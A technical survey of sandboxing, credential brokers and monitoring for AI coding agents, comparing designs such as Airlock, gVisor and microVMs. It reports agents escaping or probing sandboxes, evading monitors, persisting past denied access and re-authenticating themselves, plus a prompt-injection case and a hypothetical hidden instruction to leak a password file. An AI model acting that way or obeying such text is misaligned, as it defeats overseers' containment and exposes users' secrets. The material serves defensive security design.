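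Some programs don't work with a standard credential-injecting proxy. Grepular's *Auth Proxy Injection for LLMs* describes connecting an agent to Home Assistant, a home-automation system that can authenticate inside a continuous stream of messages rather than in a web header. This required extending the proxy to find and replace the token in those messages. Other programs reject a decrypting proxy's certificate. The devsandbox documentation suggests turning decryption off for them, but this also turns off credential injection. The designer then has to run the whole operation in a broker, give the agent a short-lived token or do without the service.

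Coarse permissions are harder to fix. A proxy can refuse a request, but it can't reduce what a token permits at the service. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score several threats from 1 to 25, before and after adding the vault. The score for secrets pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for connections with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read the user's private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. The agent's token covered every repository the user could reach, so hiding it behind a proxy wouldn't have helped if the proxy had accepted requests for all of them. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* shows how to limit access to a specific repository, and Grepular's proxy can add a credential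 to read requests but not to writes. Database access is harder to restrict because the same connection can carry a harmless query and a command that deletes everything.

Shared credentials also hide who acted. If several agents use one token, the service's log attributes all their actions to the same account. If an agent uses the developer's personal token, its push can look like the developer's own in the log. Lens, which makes tools for managing Kubernetes clusters, uses 60-second tokens and forwards each request under the agent's own name, according to Lens' *Credential Bindings*. Ganesan proposes a signed record that also names the person who authorised the action. If a service can't record these distinctions, the proxy can log them, but only for requests that pass through it.

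### Measurements of credential brokers

There is little research on this part of agent security. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review published in July 2026, found only two papers on identity and credential delegation.

Jin and colleagues tested whether prompts could make an agent reveal its credentials. When the agent held an API key for web requests, it leaked the key in every trial. With the CapSeal broker, it never did, but this result was almost guaranteed because the agent never had the key. A more useful test checked whether the broker prevented requests outside the agent's permissions. No such request succeeded in any set-up, even without a broker, so the test can't show that the broker reduces misuse. The broker added only about 0.15 ms to a web request and 0.21 ms to a remote command.

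Kenney and colleagues, who work at Corvic, ran 16 security checks on the company's vault, and it passed them all. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded although the key didn't appear in the sandbox's environment variables or in any of the files they checked. The key also didn't reach three outside services that return whatever they receive. The checks didn't cover redirects or a compromised service. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark on a system that uses the vault.

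*CredLeakBench* (2026) measures whether agents that hold credentials give them to phishing sites, so it doesn't test brokers. Microsoft, Docker and Hinds describe their proxies without reporting attack results, and Ganesan hasn't built a full version of his design. None of these sources measures how much misuse a handle limited to one operation prevents compared with a proxy that authenticates every request to a domain.

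### How much isolation and mediation need each other

One argument for combining isolation and mediation is that isolation keeps the secret out of the agent's environment, and only mediation lets the agent use it. The claim about isolation is well founded. Infisical, which makes a credential proxy, explains that when the proxy runs on the same machine as the agent, a sandbox has to stop the agent from reading the proxy's files and the user's keychain. Thakker likewise says that moving a secret to a vault on the agent's machine doesn't protect it.

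Secure hardware is a partial exception because it can sign requests without releasing the key, even if the agent runs on the same machine. But a program still has to decide which requests the hardware signs, and Ganesan's design puts that program outside the agent's reach.

The claim about mediation is too strong. Docker's proxy lets an agent use a secret after checking little more than the domain, which in the earlier notation is close to adding authenticated GitHub access to R. This works well when the service can issue a credential that permits only what the task needs, such as downloading packages from one private registry, because the service then enforces the limit itself. When the credential permits more than the task needs, a proxy has to judge individual operations. In the bug fix, this would apply to a git token that can also delete branches.

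Unlike the bug-fixing agent, an agent that restarts servers overnight can't leave the authenticated step to a person. It therefore needs both an environment that keeps the credential out and a proxy that limits the credential's use.

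## How strong the enforcing layer must be

A sandbox or a credential proxy can have the right rules and still fail if the agent can break the software that enforces them. Designers disagree about how hard an agent is likely to try to break it.

Wang and Zheng accept the computer's own kernel as the boundary for Sandlock. They assume that code in the sandbox may be hostile, but they trust the kernel and Sandlock's supervisor and don't try to defend against kernel flaws. Their reasons are mostly practical. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute on a developer's machine, and starting a container for each would cause a noticeable delay. Developers also often can't use administrator rights freely.

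Much of the harm that agents have done fits this view. The agent that deleted remote branches at Anthropic had misread an instruction, and the one that sent out an employee's cloud credentials was following a prompt the employee had pasted in. Neither incident required a kernel flaw, and even a virtual machine with the credentials folder mounted and an open network wouldn't have prevented the theft.

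Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock on the opposite assumption, that an attacker controls the agent from the start and has already taken over the kernel beneath it. They cite reports of agents escaping from containers and virtual machines through configuration mistakes and software flaws. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that advanced models, when prompted to escape, could often break out of sandboxes that had common configuration mistakes.

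An agent can attack its sandbox without bad intentions. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped when they reached a sandbox's limits, but that a newer one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's example comes from a benchmark for training a small language model, not a security exercise. InfoQ (2026) similarly says that a coding agent, unlike ordinary software, can reason about how to exploit approved services.

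The dispute therefore depends more on a model's skill and persistence than on its motives. A model that can't find kernel flaws won't get past Landlock however long it tries, and one that stops the first time it is denied access won't look for them. But a released model that normally stops may still have the skill to find them, and a prompt injection could give it a reason to try.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) takes a middle position. OpenAI relies most heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least certain how a model will behave. As the model gains broader access in deployment, the company relies more on the model's training and on other controls. OpenAI also concludes from the Hugging Face breach that sandboxing alone isn't enough for highly capable models.

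### What each design has to trust

The trusted computing base of a restriction is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the restriction to hold. To compare designs, suppose the agent has taken control of the kernel its own programs run on. This is plausible for a microVM, because products such as Docker's let the agent become administrator inside it, and an administrator can usually change the kernel.

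| Design | What has to work correctly | What still holds if the agent controls its own kernel |
|---|---|---|
| A process under kernel rules | The host's hardware and whole kernel, and the program that sets the rules | Nothing on that computer, because the agent's kernel is the host's |
| A user-space kernel, such as gVisor | The host's hardware and kernel, and the filter between the two kernels | The filter, and any limits that the host applies |
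| A microVM | The host's hardware and kernel, the hypervisor, its virtual devices and any proxy on the host | The choice of mounted folders, the proxy on the host, and the absence of credentials |
| A separate protected machine, as in Airlock | The processor, its firmware, and everything in the supervisor's machine | Limits on files and network access, protection of credentials, and the log |

With Landlock or Seatbelt, a single kernel flaw that the agent can reach through permitted system calls could remove every restriction on the computer. Sandlock's resource limits are also weaker than those the kernel can provide. Wang and Zheng say Linux control groups are better at stopping code that tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

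gVisor's substitute kernel sometimes needs the host's kernel, for instance to read a disk. Docker, whose sandboxes compete with gVisor, explains that gVisor then passes on only a tightly restricted call. An agent that took over the substitute kernel would still have to get past the filter on those calls, or find a flaw in the few that it permits.

A microVM's confinement doesn't depend on the agent's kernel if the important limits are outside that kernel. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Two are outside the agent's kernel and would still hold if the agent gained full administrator rights inside the virtual machine. The other four would not, so Anthropic keeps them minimal and relies on the outer two.

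### How Airlock separates the agent from its supervisor

Airlock, a November 2026 prototype from Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts OpenShell's agent and supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines. The processor and its firmware protect each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host. The design allows for a host that is also hostile, and even one that cooperates with the agent. The agent's machine has no usable disk or network connection of its own, so all its file and network traffic must pass through the supervisor's machine.

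When the bug-fixing agent's test program opens a file, the request takes this route:

1. The kernel in the agent's machine puts the request in a block of memory that only the two machines can read.
2. It alerts the supervisor's machine through the firmware, without involving the host.
3. A file server in the supervisor's machine finds the file, without following links out of the folder it shares, and asks a policy engine whether to allow the request.
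4. The file server returns the contents or a refusal.

An agent that controls its kernel can forge requests, but it can't skip the check. However, the policy engine applies different rules to different users of the agent's machine, and it relies on the agent's kernel to identify the user. A hijacked kernel could presumably misreport the user, so the only dependable file limits would be those that apply to the whole machine.

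The file rules are Landlock rulesets, so they have the same difficulty excluding the password file from a permitted workspace.

The supervisor handles network requests and credentials as it does in OpenShell. It also starts every connection between the two machines, so a hijacked agent can't open a connection to attack the supervisor, though it can send hostile data over an existing one.

### Logs that the agent can't rewrite

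Strong isolation can hide an agent from defenders. Companies asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The isolation that confined the agent also kept this software out. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

Airlock's supervisor machine records the agent's file accesses and network connections. It chains the records together, as Commey's broker does, and sends them to Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only log service run by Microsoft. It sends file-access records about every two seconds. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until its record is in the ledger, because nobody can take back what the agent sends.

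If an attacker later took over the supervisor's machine, the earlier records would survive, except for a few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and name lookups. The ledger limits the size of each entry, so it may hold only a count of some deleted records. Anything written after the takeover would be worthless as evidence. When nothing happens, the machine records a heartbeat every ten seconds, so an investigator can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

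The concern about logs is well founded. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

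### What Airlock excludes

Abdollahi and colleagues don't claim protection against physical attacks, flaws in the processor or firmware, or attacks that merely stop the system from working. They also exclude misuse of services that the policy permits. If the agent hid the production password in a commit and pushed it to the permitted git host, Airlock would record the connection and let the push through.

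The agent's machine and the host could still communicate secretly by encoding data in the values or timing of the exchanges that some device operations require. A hostile host could also replace the disk's contents with an older version. The team has begun connecting Airlock to a file system that detects this.

Most of these gaps matter less when the designer trusts the host. Running the supervisor in an ordinary second virtual machine would then give much of the same separation, although the hypervisor would again be part of the trusted computing base. Airlock's extra protection is most useful when an agent might break out onto the host, or when the host belongs to someone else.

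### Airlock on a development board

When the team wrote the paper, no commercial processor supported the Arm confidential-computing features that Airlock needs. They used an emulator to check that the system worked, and measured its speed on a Radxa development board, which imitates the missing features in software. The speed figures therefore only approximate how the system would perform on real hardware.

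| Measurement | Comparison system | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between two virtual machines | 38.5 microseconds, through the host | 9.9 microseconds |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 microseconds, within one machine | 30.9 microseconds |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 171.8 microseconds, within one machine | 374.5 microseconds |
| Socket throughput | Both programs in one machine | 51–70% lower |
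| Small direct writes to disk | Disk attached to the agent's machine | 13% lower throughput, 14% longer delay |
| Reads of files already in memory | The same | Within 1% |
| Small writes, each forced to disk | The same | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the delay |

The signalling result compares two ways of connecting separate machines, so it doesn't mean Airlock is faster than a single-machine sandbox. The drop in throughput is large, but the slowest transfer still ran at 4.1 gigabits per second, faster than most internet connections. Databases use forced writes to avoid losing data in a crash.

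Whole tasks slowed down much less. The team ran the agent OpenClaw on 12 benchmark tasks, six times in each set-up. Mean time per task rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds with Airlock, and to 95.0 seconds with the outside ledger. The agent spent most of that time waiting for the language model. The team didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct, and the number of steps it took varied between runs.

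These tests measure speed, not resistance to attack. The security case rests on an analysis of the design and on trust in hardware that wasn't yet available. A version for Intel or AMD processors would need changes that depend on those companies' cooperation.

### Custom components and established ones

Airlock removes the host's software from the trusted computing base but, by the team's count, adds about 12,600 lines of code to existing software. At least 9,459 of those lines run in the firmware or the supervisor's machine, where a mistake could undermine the protection. That machine also relies on a Linux kernel and OpenShell's supervisor.

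Anthropic's experience suggests that new code needs scrutiny first. The established isolation software held, but Anthropic's own proxy let a Cowork user's files out, and the company concludes that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". Skilled attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp long before AI agents arrived, so Anthropic focused its review on the newer parts around them.

The Cowork incident is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the proxy correctly applied a rule that was too broad. A widely tested proxy with the same allowlist would also have allowed the upload. The early flaw in Anthropic's sandbox runtime is better evidence, as is Commey's broker, which had seven flaws of the kind he was trying to prevent in 3,164 lines of trusted code. At the same rate, Airlock's 9,459 lines would contain about 21 such flaws. The comparison is crude because the two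 systems do different work, but it does show that a few thousand lines of code aren't necessarily safe.

Established software has also failed against stronger attackers. OpenAI used teams of agents, running on its models with the greatest hacking ability, to look for weaknesses in its research environment. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escapes from virtual machines, and ways to communicate through side effects in the hardware, but no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. The conditions favoured the agents, because they worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure and received its code and configuration details (Diario TI, *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, 2026).

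The same exercise found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool used by several web programs, including the proxy Envoy. The Straits Times reports that an attacker could have used the flaw to run code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. A custom broker that uses such a library inherits its flaws, so counting only the broker's own lines understates how much code the designer has to trust.

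A short calculation helps decide where to spend effort. Suppose an attacker can get out through either the hypervisor or the custom proxy, and has a chance *h* of finding a usable flaw in the first and *b* in the second. If the two are independent, the chance of escape is

1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *b*).

With *h* at 1% and *b* at 10%, the result is 10.9%. Halving *h* lowers it only to about 10.5%, but halving *b* lowers it to about 6%. These numbers are invented, but halving *b* helps more whenever the custom part is much weaker than the hypervisor.

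For most agents today, the custom broker or proxy is probably a weaker point than the isolation layer, because it has had less testing and has to interpret complicated requests that the agent writes. If a model has strong hacking skills and plenty of time, the designer can't rely on either layer and needs monitoring outside both.

### Sandboxes that let the job run anyway

Even a strong sandbox gives no protection if it doesn't start. GitLab, a platform for hosting and building software, runs agents on remote machines inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that, by default, the job continues without the sandbox if the runtime is missing or can't create it. GitLab puts a warning in the job's log, but the sandbox's file and network restrictions don't apply, and the agent can reach any network destination that the machine can.

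GitLab chose this default so that jobs would keep running. An instance administrator, or the owner of a top-level group of projects, can require the sandbox instead, and a job that can't create it fails. But this requirement only checks for the sandbox command. A project that uses its own system image or set-up script controls what that command is, so GitLab says the requirement can't guarantee isolation there. GitLab recommends restricting the machine's outgoing traffic with a separate firewall, which still works when the sandbox is absent.

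The set-up script is another confused deputy. It runs with access tokens belonging to the user who started the job, and GitLab warns that anyone who can edit the project's agent configuration can influence what runs under another user's authority. A stronger sandbox wouldn't reduce this risk, because the script runs outside it.

Other controls stop the work when they fail. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* says that if the service that looks up permission rules has a persistent error, the agent receives no tools. Sandlock refuses to run on a Linux kernel that lacks the Landlock features it needs. Claude Code behaves more like GitLab's sandbox, because by default it runs commands unsandboxed if a required program is missing.

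A control can also detect a problem and fail to act on it. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Someone stopped it by hand more than two hours later.

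Failures of this kind limit how much a stronger boundary can help. If one job in a hundred starts without its sandbox, replacing gVisor with a microVM for the other 99 still leaves that job unsandboxed.

### A scale for comparing sandboxes

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project for comparing sandbox products, scores the strength of each layer, including separation from the host, the network boundary, credential handling and the log. The example scores below are the project's own.

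| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No protection | Leash's resource limits |
| 1 | The agent's program can ignore the limit | Secrets in E2B's environment variables |
| 2 | Ordinary software enforces the limit | Claude Code's rules about harmful actions |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and the program can't undo it | Nono's handling of credentials |
| 4 | The thing to attack isn't there | E2B's microVM |

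Another score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the user can set each limit. The project writes the two scores together, so 4.1 means a very strong limit that the user can only switch on or off. E2B, which rents out hosted sandboxes, gets 4.1 for separating the agent from the host but 1.1 for credentials. The scores make such gaps easy to find. The project calls the common combination of a strong virtual machine, an open network and readable credentials a "false sense of security".

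The scale ranks mechanisms by type rather than by how long they withstand an attack. A microVM gets the highest score, although OpenAI's agents found escapes from virtual machines. The scale also doesn't account for whose kernel enforces a limit. Inside a microVM, a rule in the guest's kernel could score 3 even though it would disappear once the agent became administrator. A rule in a proxy on the host would survive that change but score only 2.

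When users combine two products, the project takes the higher of their two scores for each layer, which assumes that each product keeps its strength in the combination. But a policy tool installed inside the agent's virtual machine may lose its strength if the agent can switch it off. The scores are a first version awaiting community review, so they are better for finding missing protections than for choosing between products with similar scores.

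### Testing a boundary against a particular model

The strength that is enough for one model may not be enough for the next, so testers need to repeat the same trials with each new model. They should run the designs on isolated copies, correctly configured, with a marked secret outside the agent's environment and a server that the testers control. Four trials would answer different parts of the question:

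- **Ordinary work.** Give the model tasks that the sandbox partly blocks, without mentioning escape, and measure how much time it spends looking for a way around.
- **A direct attack.** Tell the model to reach the secret or the server, and give it the design's code and configuration.
- **A lost kernel.** Start the agent with control of its own kernel and check which limits still hold.
- **A failed start.** Remove something that the sandbox needs and check that the job stops.

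For the direct attack, the time and computing power needed to find the first escape are more useful measures than a success rate, because testers can compare them with what the model might spend in real use. A success rate would be misleading because finding a flaw may take thousands of attempts, after which the same flaw may work every time.

Suppose deployed agents will run for a million hours and, judging by the first trial, will spend 0.1% of that time, or about 1,000 hours, looking for ways around their limits. If a team of the same agents searched for 10,000 hours without escaping, that would give some assurance. If they escaped after 50 hours, the boundary would be too weak for that model unless monitors reliably caught and stopped them first. The test should also allow for an attacker directing the agents, who would make them search much harder.

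Testers should also record which part failed. If the model broke through the kernel rules but not the microVM, the designer should use the microVM for that model. If it escaped from every design through the same custom proxy, the designer should repair or replace the proxy before moving to stronger isolation.

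## What each design costs and where it fits

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox. Complaints included the trouble of sharing files with the sandbox and setting up tools and logins again inside it. The figure is only a rough indication, because Prasakis recruited people through his own contacts and university forums and develops a sandbox himself. Inconvenience is also a security problem, since it can lead people to run agents without a sandbox.

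### Start-up time

Most of the delay at start-up comes from filling the environment with software; creating the boundary takes much less time. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed a container whose image (the set of files it starts from) wasn't yet on the machine. The container took 17.4 seconds to be ready, and 15.0 of those seconds were spent downloading and unpacking one layer of the image, which held three Python packages.

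Start-up can be slow even without a download. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 runs of coding tasks in containers. Preparing the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, although the images were already on the machine. Most of the preparation was remapping file ownership in the images, which ranged from 2.9 to 17.3 GB. Containers that share the host's kernel, as these did, have a weaker boundary but can still start slowly.

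Snapshots avoid much of this work. Sivaraman's team saved the memory of a container after it had loaded a large Python package. Restoring that memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, while loading the compiled package from disk took 1.00 to 2.80 seconds. *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on macOS desktops in virtual machines, cut start-up from about five minutes to under 30 seconds by sharing one 52 GB disk image and storing only each machine's changes, instead of copying the whole disk for each one.

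The type of boundary also matters less in longer sessions. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared containers, hosted sandboxes and cloud virtual machines. For a trivial command, the slowest took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. When the job included cloning a repository and running its tests, the cloud machine took only about 1.9 times as long as the hosted sandbox. Runs of 150 actions took between 23.4 and 42.5 seconds, excluding the model's time. A user might not notice the 19-second difference, but a company that trains models on a million such runs would pay for over 5,000 extra hours of machine time. Graviet and colleagues work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, the type that started fastest in the test.

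How often the harness creates a sandbox can affect speed more than which kind it creates. By Wang and Zheng's timings, 200 trivial commands would take about 53 seconds with a new Docker container for each and about 1.2 seconds in Sandlock. If the harness keeps one container open, Docker's start-up delay occurs only once. Sandlock's speed is therefore most useful when each command needs its own rules.

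### Overhead during the run

Once a container is running, it adds little delay. In *Nexus* (2026), the same service took between 0.026 and 1.187 ms longer per request in Docker than outside it. Abdollahi and colleagues found that even in Airlock, which adds much more machinery, model calls took over 70% of the total time.

A virtual machine isn't necessarily slower at basic operations either. *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary containers with containers that each have their own kernel in a virtual machine. A simple system call took 96 nanoseconds in the virtual machine and 404 in the ordinary container, where protections against hardware attacks slowed it down. The ordinary container was also slower in a database test with many small file operations. But that test kept its files in memory, so it doesn't measure access to folders mounted from the host, which Docker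 and Cowork both rely on.

Memory is a bigger constraint. Zheng's team found that the agent's own software used about 185 MB, but running tests could push the total to 2–4 GB for a second or two. A server with 128 GB of memory could hold only 32 to 64 agents if each reserved its peak.

Virtual machines often receive memory in large blocks because small ones take more work to manage. In Wu's traces of coding agents, large blocks wasted an average of 23.3% of the memory. Small blocks reduce the waste but slow down a virtual machine that runs inside another, a common arrangement on rented servers. Judging from Wu's estimates, which are based on tool calls alone, tasks in these nested machines took about 30% longer with small blocks than with large ones. Wu's team built ParaCell to avoid this trade-off.

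### Keeping rules and images up to date

Mediation needs people to write rules and revise them when the work changes. GitLab plans to let group and project owners set each of an agent's tools to "always allow", "always ask" or "always deny". GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* describes a file of network rules in the project's repository, where branch protection and merge approval control any changes. If a job needs a new service, one person may therefore have to propose the change and another approve it.

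This gives the organisation a record of each change, but it can make the full policy harder to follow. GitLab administrators can let projects allow domains beyond those on the central allowlist, so the set of permitted destinations can grow without anyone changing that list.

Ordinary software also needs exceptions. Wang and Zheng ran unmodified Python, Node and common build tools in Sandlock, but first had to grant access to the folders where the tools keep temporary files. Sandlock doesn't accept wildcards in host names, so a developer has to list every permitted host, which makes the list longer but prevents some overly broad grants.

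A rule can become outdated even if nobody edits it. Anthropic notes that a tool hosted elsewhere can change after a customer approves it, whereas a customer can inspect a local tool and pin it to one version. Customers therefore need to approve hosted tools repeatedly.

Isolation needs fewer rules about individual actions, but someone has to maintain the environments. Zheng's experiment used 114 images that took up 456 GB. In Cowork, updates to the virtual machine could break the local MCP servers inside it, which is partly why Anthropic moved them out.

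### When the restriction stops the work

An agent may discover partway through a task that its environment lacks something. Sivaraman's team examined 6,833 recorded sessions and found that in 30.8% of them the agent imported new packages after its first turn. The first step therefore often doesn't reveal everything a task will need, though the 30.8% isn't a failure rate, because a well-stocked image might already contain those packages.

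An agent may also need different resources each time it runs the same task. When Zheng's team ran one task three times, the agent produced three entirely different solutions and took between 222 and 402 seconds. A list of the resources used in the first run might have left out something the second needed.

Mediation can supply the missing resource during the run, but it blocks some legitimate work too. Commey's prototype finished 43 of 46 ordinary operations.

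A sandbox that fails to start can also stop all work, as happened in the first version of Cowork. GitLab's default avoids such interruptions by running the job without its sandbox, which is less secure. Cowork's later design, which runs only code inside the virtual machine, is a better compromise because no code has to run unprotected when the machine fails.

### What defenders can't see

Companies often install endpoint detection software, which monitors employees' computers for suspicious programs and files. Companies evaluating Anthropic's Cowork found that this software can't monitor activity inside a virtual machine. Logs that arrive after a theft are too late to stop it. Anthropic advises other designers to expect this objection from security teams and plan for it early.

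Monitoring software inside the virtual machine would restore some visibility into the agent's activity, but an agent with administrator rights there could switch it off. A process sandbox is a weaker boundary, but one advantage is that the agent's programs remain visible to the host's software.

A checked exit can also record every request it allows or refuses. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a microVM system that produces records a third party can verify and checks each changed file before returning it to the user. Such records show what left the environment and who or what allowed it, but investigators may still need logs from inside the environment to learn how the agent produced a file or why it made a request.

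### The conditions that decide the fit

An agent may be unable to finish a task if its environment lacks a resource that the task turns out to need. If the environment contains resources the task doesn't need, the agent has unnecessary access. Even when the environment contains exactly the resources the task needs, the agent can misuse one of them, for example by deleting a branch with a credential meant for pushing one.

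Isolation alone works well when the designer can make *R* close to *N* and can tolerate anything the agent might do with the environment's contents. Matching *R* to *N* is easier when the designer knows in advance what the task needs. A nightly build uses much the same packages every time, while an agent investigating an unfamiliar fault may need almost anything. For tasks with such unpredictable needs, the designer can either put more into the environment or let the agent request additions, which requires mediation.

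The second part is easier if the agent can work on copies. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a tool that copies a 1,000-file project in 6.3 ms on a Mac and about 35 ms on ext4, a common Linux file system. On the Mac, it saves time by skipping git's records and installed dependencies. Copying is harder outside ordinary code. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that git worktrees, a common way to give each agent its own copy, duplicate every file and handle large binary files badly. According to *TClone* (2026), existing agent environments can't quickly copy a live personal desktop and later merge the agent's work with what the user did in the meantime. Copies also don't help when the task is to change the original, such as restarting a broken server.

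The more outside services an agent must change, the more mediation it needs. If it changes none, it can work offline. If it changes one, a person can often perform the final step, or the service can issue a narrow credential. If it changes many, the designer has to cover every route to each effect. Microsoft says an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one incident and reach the same effect through three different tools. In that case, a single checked exit is easier to manage than a separate check in each tool.

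If an effect can be undone, the check can wait until the work is finished. Zhao's tool lets the agent work freely in a copy of the project and asks for approval before applying changes to the real one. From the logs of 52 real sessions, Zhao calculates that this would reduce approval requests from 53.3% of tool calls to 1.1%. Each remaining approval covers more work, though, so it deserves a more careful review. Actions that can't be undone, such as sending a message or deleting a database, still need review beforehand.

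Approval also requires somebody who can judge the request. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* tells users to check where links lead, look for unexpected command options, and decide whether the task really needs a sensitive file. Developers can sometimes do this, but most office workers can't, and nobody is there to do it when an agent runs unattended. Anthropic recommends basing the strength of isolation on how well the user can oversee the agent. In its usage data, experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more, which suggests that skilled oversight doesn't require approving every step.

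If several people share one agent, the environment and the policy both have to depend on who is asking. Separate environments are usually enough for a service that hosts many customers, each with their own agent.

Under any of these designs, a model that is better at attacking its environment needs a stronger boundary. Wang and Zheng consider Sandlock suitable for a developer's workstation but recommend microVMs for running hostile code from several customers. For a model that can find flaws in hypervisors, even a microVM needs further barriers and outside monitoring.

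These conditions can conflict. An overnight repair agent may take actions that can't be undone when nobody is present to approve them. The designer should then reduce what the agent may do alone, because neither a stronger sandbox nor a quicker approval process would solve the problem.

### Six settings

| Setting | Fitting design | Condition that decides it | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
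| Hosted code execution | A temporary environment with its own kernel for each session, without credentials or open internet access | The inputs can be copied, and strangers' code shares the hardware | Customers want the code to act on their outside accounts, which calls for a checked exit |
| A developer's own machine | A process sandbox with secrets removed, and approval for exceptions | A competent person is present, and needs emerge during the work | Unattended runs or hostile repositories, which call for a microVM and a copy of the project |
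| A desktop assistant for non-programmers | A virtual machine with selected folders and a checked exit | The user can't judge commands | Sending messages or money, which calls for approval in plain terms such as the recipient and the amount |
| An automated build job | A disposable environment with a fixed package mirror and a narrow credential | The needs are mostly known, and nobody is present | Deployment to live services, which calls for a separate approved step |
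| A shared agent with production access | A microVM for each agent, an environment limited by the requester's role, and one checked exit | It changes live services for people with different rights | A small, fixed set of tools and no code execution, for which checks at the services may be enough |
| Evaluation of models with strong cyber abilities | Separate machines with simulated targets, no route to the internet and monitoring from outside | The model may be able to break its environment | Evidence that the model can't escape, which would justify a simpler microVM |

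The choice for a developer's own machine is the least clear. A full copy in a microVM is safer, but some projects depend on software the developer has set up on the host. A separate user account is a lighter option. Help Net Security's *Hazmat* describes an open-source tool that runs the agent under its own account and shares only the project folder. Before the agent starts, the user can see which paths and services it can reach. On macOS, the tool also backs up the project, which helps if files are damaged but not if they are stolen.

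GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* similarly distinguishes local work from build jobs. When tools aren't strictly limited, GitLab's local modes rely mainly on human approval, while its build jobs rely on sandboxing and narrower tools. GitLab explains elsewhere that, by default, these jobs run in a temporary pipeline and can reach only the GitLab server. This design suits an automated job well if the job stops when its sandbox can't start.

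A shared agent that writes and runs code needs isolation as well as checks at each service. Azure SRE Agent is one example. It once logged itself back in to GitHub, and checks at each service wouldn't have prevented that. Octopus Deploy, which makes software for deploying applications, argues that the idea of a sandbox has little meaning for shared agents, because they call a few specialised tools that are ordinary web services, which companies already know how to secure. This argument is convincing for an agent that can only look up an order or book a room.

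For cyber evaluations, the table leaves out approved internal services that lead to the internet, because OpenAI's agents escaped through one. If a test needs packages, evaluators can put them in the environment beforehand. If it needs a live website, they can often build a copy.

### An illustration: the bug fix under three designs

The following trace is hypothetical. It assumes that the developer wants a fix on a new branch, that git doesn't track the password file, and that the new package's documentation contains a hidden instruction to put that file in the branch.

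In the first design, the developer gives the agent a fresh clone, without the password file, on an isolated machine with no network. The developer downloads the package beforehand in a separate environment and adds it to that machine.

| Step, isolated copy without network | What is permitted | What is asked | What harm remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and edit the code | Everything in the clone | Nothing | The agent can write faulty or harmful code |
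| Install the package | The supplied files | Nothing, unless another package is missing | The package can tamper with the clone |
| Run the tests | Any program, including the local test database | Nothing | Hostile code can falsify the results |
| Push the branch | Nothing, because the developer does this | A review of the finished changes | The developer may miss harmful code and run it later |

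This design requires one decision, made when the work is complete. If the agent finds it needs a second package, the work stops until the developer supplies it.

The second design uses a broker on the developer's machine and works on the real project. It resembles Commey's prototype but can also download packages and push a branch.

| Step, broker on the user's machine | What is permitted | What is asked | What harm remains |
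|---|---|---|---|
| Read and edit the code | Ordinary files in the real project | Access to the password file or to files that other tools run | The developer may approve a bad request, and the rules may omit a sensitive file |
| Install the package | A download by the broker, then installation without a network | Approval of each new package | The package can damage unprotected project files |
| Run the tests | Simple test programs without a network | Nothing | Hostile tests can damage the same files |
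| Push the branch | One push with a credential that only the broker holds | Approval of the exact commit | The developer may miss harmful code or a disguised secret |

If the agent follows the hidden instruction here, it asks to read the password file, and the developer sees the file's real name and decides whether to allow it. Tests that connect to a local database or start several workers would fail under the prototype's rules, so some of the work may also need further exceptions.

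In the third design, the agent works on a fresh clone in a microVM. A proxy outside the microVM holds the git credential and checks all traffic.

| Step, microVM with a checked exit | What is permitted | What is asked | What harm remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and edit the code | Everything in the clone | Nothing | The agent can write faulty or harmful code |
| Install the package | Downloads from the registry | Access to any other host | The package can tamper with the clone, and requests can carry data out |
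| Run the tests | Any program, including the local test database | Nothing | Hostile code may exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or proxy |
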